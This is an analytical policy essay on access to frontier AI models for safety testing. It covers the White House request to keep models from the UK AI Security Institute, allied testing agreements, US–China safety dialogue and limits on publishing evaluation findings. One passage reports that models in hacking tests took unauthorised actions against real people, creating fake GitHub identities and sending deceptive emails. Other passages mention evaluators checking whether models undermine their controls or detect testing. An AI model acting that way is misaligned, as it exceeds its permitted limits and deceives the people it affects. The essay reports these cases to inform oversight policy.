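The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who hasn't fixed them yet, so it makes some sense that the US government wanted time to fix its own systems first.

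That is a better reason for delaying a release to foreign companies than for keeping a model from an allied testing body, which is supposed to find problems and report them to the developer. The UK AISI had recently caught agents acting without authorisation in its own tests, which might have made the White House more cautious, but the official quoted by Politico didn't mention this.

The official also said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But the UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results within a week of that model's announcement and tested Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim unless US agencies had always finished first. Either the request changed very little, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

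Waiting for another government can use up most of the time available for testing. Suppose a developer has a model ready three weeks before launch and US agencies take two of those weeks. The UK AISI would have one week left, barely enough for the automated tests in its 2024 plan. Ticong points out that it would lose the kind of access Anthropic described in September 2025, when the company said it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, with non-public configurations and internal security information, and had used their findings to change its defences.

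Mythos 5.1 is the only model the UK AISI is publicly known to have missed. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also links the request to Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna, but neither company had confirmed this. All three had launched two days before Politico's story, so the request could no longer affect their pre-release testing.

The two companies' known actions differ. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations and that it was working with the government to expand access "as quickly as possible". Politico took this to mean that Anthropic had so far agreed to the request. OpenAI had let the UK AISI test Astra three weeks before the story, and no report shows that it later withheld anything. Accounts of the request do not mention Google DeepMind, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists it among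 the companies whose models the institute could test again. The request may have covered more companies than Politico knew, or The Telegraph may just have listed the main developers.

Much of this account relies on unnamed sources. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Bloomberg cited an unnamed British official. There is firmer evidence that the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1, because its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it. But the claim that Anthropic withheld the model *because* of the White House is inferred from the company's wording and the timing.

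The reversal is no better documented. Butcher, following The Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times. As Reuters described the change, American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain without upsetting the administration, but they were not required to.

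Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's story and The Telegraph's. The date of the request is not public. The UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the reported reversal.

Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that British officials feared a lasting change in which only Washington would review frontier models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought that any British AI strategy relying on the UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious". That looks too pessimistic after the reversal, but the episode did show how easily the testing can be interrupted. A private request was apparently enough in September, whereas in June the government needed a legal order that its critics could challenge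 in court.

### What allied institutes promise each other

Agreements between governments or their institutes can cover shared findings, staff exchanges, coordinated tests and access to models. Partners learn what a model can do from shared findings, and their testers learn how to test for this through staff exchanges. In coordinated tests, the partners examine the same model and compare results. Access to the model lets each partner investigate its own questions, and only this would have helped Britain in September.

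The April 2024 agreement between the UK and US institutes covers all four, according to AISI's summary. The later agreements are more modest. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a British–Australian agreement from May. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced a British–Canadian agreement on 13 October, two days after news that Britain had regained access to American models.

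| | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Australia, May 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing findings | Yes | Yes, on capabilities, risks and testing practice | Yes, including through intelligence channels |
| Staff exchange | Yes | Not mentioned | "Exploring" |
| Coordinated tests | Yes | Joint research on testing methods, but no joint tests mentioned | "Exploring" |
| Access to models | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

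Under the British–American agreement, the two countries' institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. In July 2026, between the export controls and the September request, they tested Kimi K3 and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models. Technical cooperation therefore continued through a summer of political trouble, at least on a Chinese model that neither government had to protect.

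But the promise to share access to models was weak from the start. Neither institute owns the models it tests, so it needs the developer's consent to share one with a partner. The US center also has no power over the officials who blocked access. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose head signed the June letter, and the September request came from the White House.

Australia's agreement with Britain suits a country still setting up its institute, because Australia can learn from British testers before it has many of its own. The two countries will also support the international network of institutes. Canada already has an institute, and its agreement with Britain goes further on sensitive information. They will use the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A British tester could use them to warn Canada about a dangerous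 capability that neither government wants to publish. The two governments also plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and will work on security standards that each can recognise.

A paper from the University of Surrey, written in response to the June controls, advises mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This addresses the right problem, because a contract with Anthropic is little use if the US government forbids the company to honour it. But such a guarantee would have to bind the whole US government, and the 2024 agreement between the two institutes evidently didn't. At the G7 summit in June, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. Chatham House warned that this would increase fears of a gap between the countries in the scheme and everyone else.

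### Options for a country without a frontier developer

A country can make its own agreement with a developer, as Britain has. Its testers can then choose their own questions, talk to the company's engineers and report problems while there is still time to fix them. The UK AISI has tested more than 30 models, which shows that this can work well without a law. But Britain has a large technical staff to offer in return, and it still needed Washington's consent. Other countries can probably expect something closer to ENISA's experience. The agency began testing Mythos 5 three months after the model's release, when Anthropic had launched a newer version.

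Relying on a partner's results is much cheaper, because a small country doesn't need to find scarce specialists or protect a secret model from thieves. A warning from the UK AISI about a model's hacking skills is as useful to a bank in Wellington as to one in London. But the partner may not study what matters locally. British tests in English won't show whether a model's safeguards fail in Korean or Swahili, and American agencies may keep their findings classified. The country also depends on its partner's access to models. When the UK AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1, countries that rely on its work went without its results for that model too.

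Models that anyone can download are the easiest to test, because testers need no permission and can remove the safeguards, train the model further and repeat an experiment as often as they like. These tests could also cover models that the White House doesn't review, since its process applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The drawback is that downloadable models lag behind frontier models. In June, Andrew Strait of the UK AISI put the lag at perhaps five to seven months, as Figueiredo (2026) reports in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

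A delay of that length may be acceptable for planning a national defence. Criminals can download the same open models and remove the safeguards, so a test of an open model shows what many attackers can already do. It can't show whether the safeguards on the newest version of Claude or ChatGPT work, since each company builds its own. If testers find that an open model is dangerous, the developer can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

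A small country would probably get the most for its money by combining its partners' reports with its own tests of open models in its languages. It could add an agreement with a company if one were offered. None of this would let it demand access to a new closed model before its citizens start using it.

To guarantee access, a country needs a law that bars developers from offering a model there until the national institute has tested it. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued for compulsory testing, because an institute that relies on developers to volunteer "has no teeth". A law would apply to every developer equally, and a company couldn't end the arrangement when the results became embarrassing. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act goes part of the way by allowing the European Commission to request access to general-purpose models for evaluation.

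Such a law works best in a large market. A developer would be reluctant to give up the EU's customers, but it might skip a small country or launch there months late. The law also has little force when a company isn't trying to sell there. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so a ban on selling it in Britain would have cost the company nothing, even though criminals who stole the model could have used it against British targets.

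The United States may also retaliate against foreign rules it dislikes. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less. In October the British government proposed powers to test AI companies' systems anywhere in the world, in the same weeks that it regained access through lobbying. If Britain used those powers on a model that the US government had told the developer to withhold, the developer would have to defy one of the two governments. It would probably defy Britain, because the US government has already shown that it can take a model away from users everywhere.

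## Safety research shared between China and the West

Britain had access to unreleased American models, so it could protest at losing it. No public agreement gives China access to unreleased Western models, or Western governments access to unreleased Chinese ones. Chinese and Western scientists do exchange research, which creates a problem because a finding that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful.

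Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get models to do what people want, but it also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. The same could happen with agents. If American researchers found a way to keep an agent on task, a Chinese developer could use it to prevent accidents, and the Chinese army could use it to build a more dependable agent.

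### Sorting research by risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which a country could lose by cooperating:

- The work makes AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It helps the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It exposes secrets about something other than AI. Researchers can't study how AI might attack a power grid, for example, without knowing the grid's weak points.
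- It gives a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

A common definition of an "AI incident" does well on this test. American and Chinese officials would mostly be writing down what both already know, so neither side's models would improve. They could agree on the wording without describing any real incident or giving each other access to their computers. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies use standard-setting to advance their own interests, and a government might push for a definition that excludes incidents that would embarrass it. The risk also rises once the two sides start reporting real incidents, because a useful report may reveal what a model can do or how somebody broke into it.

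Joint testing of models' hacking ability is a poor candidate for cooperation. To find out the most a model can do, testers have to share their best techniques for drawing out its abilities, and those techniques often work just as well outside the test. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A good test also gives a rival a target to train towards. The questions may draw on secret knowledge, and the partners might need access to each other's models and testing systems, which either could tamper with. Even American competitors find this kind of work hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

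Some tests, such as those for bias or false information, are much less sensitive. So the specific topic can matter more than the broader area it belongs to.

Bucknall and colleagues also judge research on verification fairly suitable for cooperation. This research develops methods for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Such methods needn't make any model better. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about weaknesses in its hardware, and a partner who helped design a method could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the methods in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds such flaws.

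The analysis covers only the risks of cooperation, and accounting for the benefits could change the ranking. Shared definitions are safe largely because they contain little new information, so each side probably learns less from them than it would from a joint experiment.

### The Singapore meetings

Singapore has good relations with both countries and has hosted the broadest meetings. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met there to discuss which safety problems researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The Chinese contributors came from universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and none came from a large Chinese AI company. All the contributors took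 part as individuals.

The organisers drafted the text from existing research agendas and revised it after hearing from participants. They sorted the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. They also identified "areas of mutual interest", where a developer loses little by sharing, such as the threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable. They compared these areas to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange.

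The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries, and this time Chinese companies took part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as from the same five American companies or laboratories as in 2025. The British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part. Neither year's list gives the US center as anyone's affiliation, and the 2026 list includes nobody from DeepSeek or from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models that British and American testers have examined.

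The 2025 agenda treated research on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse as part of control. The 2026 agenda made it a separate fourth area, because prevention had not been enough. It also gave more attention to models that anyone can download, models that can detect when they are being tested, and developers' growing use of AI to oversee other AI. It also covered hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets.

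The participants also produced a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, which include giving an agent no more access than it needs, keeping records of what it does and being able to interrupt it. The report compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU and draws on practices at leading developers. Three months later, American security agencies published very similar advice. The resemblance suggests that Chinese and American engineers could agree on a good deal. It doesn't show that the report influenced the agencies, because both texts borrow from ordinary computer security.

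Neither agenda requires anyone to fund or carry out the research, and no American and Chinese developers appear to have announced a joint experiment as a result. Bengio and colleagues also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. The developers in those cases lacked a reason to use the methods, and more shared research would not have given them one.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

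The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller, and their participants write recommendations to governments. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the dialogues in October 2023. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises them with local partners. The forum's head, Fynn Heide, had co-written *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide to such events that drew on earlier unofficial diplomacy between rival countries.

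Roughly 20 to 30 people signed each of the first four statements, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Signatories' AI companies | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | None of the main developers | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI | Ban on systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
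| Venice, September 2024 | Anthropic, Zhipu AI | Emergency agreements between states; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Anthropic, StepFun, RealAI | Red lines that outsiders can verify; proof of safety from developers |

The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on AI-driven attacks that could cause widespread harm to society. In the statement, which appears in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories warned that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on, and put into law, levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They also called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

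The London scientists recommended that each leading country build its own capacity to test models for hacking and biological risks, and that countries share signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another. This fits the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues quite well, since each side would run its most sensitive tests itself and share the information needed to catch attackers who threaten them both.

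The dialogues have led to some research. Bengio and two Safe AI Forum staff members worked on the 2025 study of what rivals can share, which follows up on the Venice proposal on verification. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Heide also led a delegation to a joint safety seminar in Beijing in March 2026. This is a modest output for five meetings, but the scientists mainly wanted to persuade governments and company executives, some of whom they met in Beijing and Shanghai.

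### China's institutes and developers

China is not in the Network. Its nearest equivalent to a national AI institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing universities and research bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research organisation, traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. In July 2025 the association hosted the first main session on AI safety at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Most of its known activity is hosting events like this, so a Western institute that wants a partner with its own large testing staff may have to approach one of the member bodies.

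The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, works more directly with developers. In 2024 it published voluntary safety commitments signed by 17 companies. The commitments resemble the pledges developers made in Seoul, but the companies made them within China, to a body tied to the ministry that oversees their industry. The academy's staff have also taken part in IDAIS and the Singapore process.

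China and the West may also mean different things by safety. President Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a speech in July 2026, apparently for the first time. Contributors to Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by losing control, that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The day before the speech, an essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal had used a wider idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement and power. Negotiators could therefore agree on the words "human control" but understand them to impose different obligations.

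### The official dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

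On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

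The White House and Chinese announcements each cover the dialogue and the channel in three sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House text refers to the technology as "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text refers to it as AI, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on Trump's term.

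A near miss earlier in 2026 shows how such a channel could help. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about analysts at US Special Operations Command who used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the episode to the new channel. If the troops had boarded, American officials would have needed a quick way to explain that the mistake came from software.

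In late September the channel was still a concept, according to Huxiu. The two sides had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, and China had not named an office to answer the calls. No text published since appears to resolve either point.

Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up the difference between them. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

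Bessent went further in an interview on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that a week later neither side had explained how it would work. The details matter because a human with only seconds to approve an AI's choice of target is still technically involved in the decision.

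Nothing in the September announcements provides for sharing research, test results or models. For now, the dialogue is a place to exchange views.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, between the two summits, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. Exporters of open-source technology would also get simpler licensing. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

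A Chinese scientist can still discuss a published safety paper with foreign colleagues, but unpublished work is riskier to share. If a team in Shanghai sent a partner in London the code for a new way of monitoring agents, that might count as exporting a listed technology. The partners could avoid the problem by publishing before they collaborate, but most joint research is published afterwards.

The exemption for published research is particularly awkward for dangerous findings. A researcher who discovers a new way around a model's safeguards should normally warn developers privately and publish only after they have had time to fix it. Under the draft, published information is clearly exempt, but the private warning might need paperwork. The commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims, so it may settle this in the final version. US export rules also treat published research more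 leniently than unpublished technology, which gives scientists in both countries a reason to keep their joint work public.

### The case against cooperation

Opponents can point to past cooperation that strengthened China's AI industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015, a team at the laboratory invented a neural network design that greatly advanced AI around the world. This research was commercial, and American companies also gained from it, but it still shows how hard it is to keep knowledge and skilled people within one country.

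Trust is also low. On 8 September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on the answers of someone else's model. American officials who believe the accusation will expect the same companies to search any joint project for useful techniques. It is hard for the Chinese side to trust an offer of partnership while Washington restricts the chips that China needs. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Washington announced new restrictions around the time of the Shenzhen meeting.

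Opponents can also point to the dialogues' record. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists proposed that nobody should build AI that enables cyberattacks. Two years later in London, many of the same people wrote that such systems already existed. The scientists were hardly to blame, since they had no power over the developers, but this suggests that agreement among scientists does little to restrain companies.

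### The case for it

The best argument for cooperation is that China and the West face some of the same threats from people outside either government. A criminal could use a downloaded model to attack hospitals in either place, and downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Western users already depend on Chinese safety work, too. Huxiu reports that Chinese models get about three times as much traffic as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, so the ratio is probably lower elsewhere. But if a shared technique made Chinese models harder to hijack, it would protect many people outside China.

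The United States set a good precedent in the early 1960s, when it told the Soviet Union how it built locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything important about the weapons, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. Sharing a method for removing dangerous biology from training data might be similar, since a Chinese developer that used it would make its model less useful to terrorists without improving it at most other things.

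In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that safety talks also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, a group of American researchers who visited Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue.

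Much of the disagreement depends on how far ahead the United States is. Huxiu cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model beat the best Chinese one in only about 55% of users' comparisons. If the gap is that small, American developers have less to lose by sharing. But those users were judging chatbots' answers, and British and American testers found in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for research on hacking than for work such as stopping chatbots from encouraging suicidal users.

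## Who controls the findings

American and Chinese officials haven't settled what they will tell each other about AI incidents. People in democratic countries also can't be sure what their own governments and companies will tell them. Institutes and private evaluators test models, but often a minister, a White House official or an employee of the company that made the model can delay the results, cut parts of them or keep all of them private.

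### What the UK AISI publishes

The UK AISI is part of a ministry, so ministers are ultimately responsible for what it publishes. The ministry's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't cover publishing test results, and any separate testing contracts are private.

In practice the institute publishes a good deal, including findings that embarrass its partners and itself. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the institute's count of 19 unauthorised actions that models took against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute could have left out the models' names if it mainly wanted to please developers.

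Other findings reach the public through system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. The developer writes the card, and readers can't tell whether it left anything out.

People can also ask for the institute's documents under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. But the Act's exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information supplied in confidence could cover most test results.

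### Private evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI brought private evaluators into their offices. The public knows more about these evaluators' publication rights than about either government institute's.

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make all its safety information public. Some would help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Staff of METR, an American non-profit, therefore see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

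One of METR's reports of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

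Readers therefore know the evidence exists, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it well. This is a serious gap because much of the redacted evidence, as METR acknowledged, had more than one plausible interpretation.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described Anthropic's right to redact METR's report as covering "certain sensitive findings". METR described a much broader right to redact any non-public information, which includes nearly everything that makes inside access valuable.

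The terms have still improved. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1, the model that Anthropic withheld from the UK AISI. METR wrote the first draft, but Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it for the company's system card. By November, METR could publish a partial disagreement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

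OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Each has different terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Under the terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
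- **Transluce**, a non-profit research group, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it keeps editorial control, but that OpenAI may ask for redactions and that it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run.
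- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee the company will see them without redactions. Transluce can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions significantly affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

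The ban on publishing results about internal models undercuts one of the main reasons for having evaluators inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model. If it finds a similar problem in one, it can tell OpenAI and the board committee, but not the public.

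| Arrangement | Who publishes | What others can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The institute; developers also report some of its findings | Ministers oversee it; the memoranda with companies don't cover publication |
| US center | The center, until about June 2026 | Trump administration officials reportedly stopped its reports on models |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did |
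| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce can't publish on internal models |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each evaluator | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

### How the US center stopped publishing

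The US center, then called CAISI, published evaluations under its own name until spring 2026. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites two reports, from September 2025 and 1 May 2026, on open-weight models by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the 2 June executive order on testing frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

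The evidence that the center stopped publishing is stronger than the evidence about who stopped it. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. But nobody appears to have published a written instruction to stop. The reported reason has also become less convincing, because the White House said on 3 August that officials had finished the framework the order called for.

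The center still did some work publicly, taking part in the published test of Kimi K3 in July and helping issue the ten practices for AI incidents in October. Its favourable opinion of Fable's new safeguards became public only because Anthropic, which sells Fable, reported it.

The center's leadership changed repeatedly in the same months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Transformer reported that observers partly blamed the removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. By 24 April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, would take over. Fall left in July. *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reported that the Commerce Department confirmed the departure and said Arvind Raman, the director of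 NIST, would be acting head. Axios's unnamed sources said Fall had resigned. In November the center still had no permanent director.

In May, the Commerce Department also removed the section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

Accounts of the White House's control over the center come almost entirely from unnamed officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October. In that report, a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running the center when the instruction to stop publishing arrived. A White House official said that three of the center's senior officials would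 move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

The Associated Press had different sources for its November report, two former government officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two requested anonymity to protect people who still work there. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

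The two reports support each other, but they could describe different arrangements, and neither shows that anyone changed a test result. But Cairncross was one of the officials who reportedly told the center to stop publishing, and if The Information is right, he was also due to help manage the center's senior staff.

### Dependence on companies

Critics make two different charges about control over findings. One is that evaluators depend on companies, which can withdraw access.

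The UK AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, and the private evaluators depend on companies even more. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, though it may screen them only for things like security and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't agreed on the details. Transluce could therefore lose its next project over a harsh report, even if OpenAI never gives that as the reason.

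A company can also shape the findings by limiting what the evaluators see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared OpenAI's programme with Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four evaluators seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

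Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This helps keep rumours out of a safety report. But an engineer who privately doubts that a monitoring system works may have no documents to support the doubt, and OpenAI would have little reason to confirm it. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

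OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Transluce does not claim to have employee-like access and describes its project as a first step.

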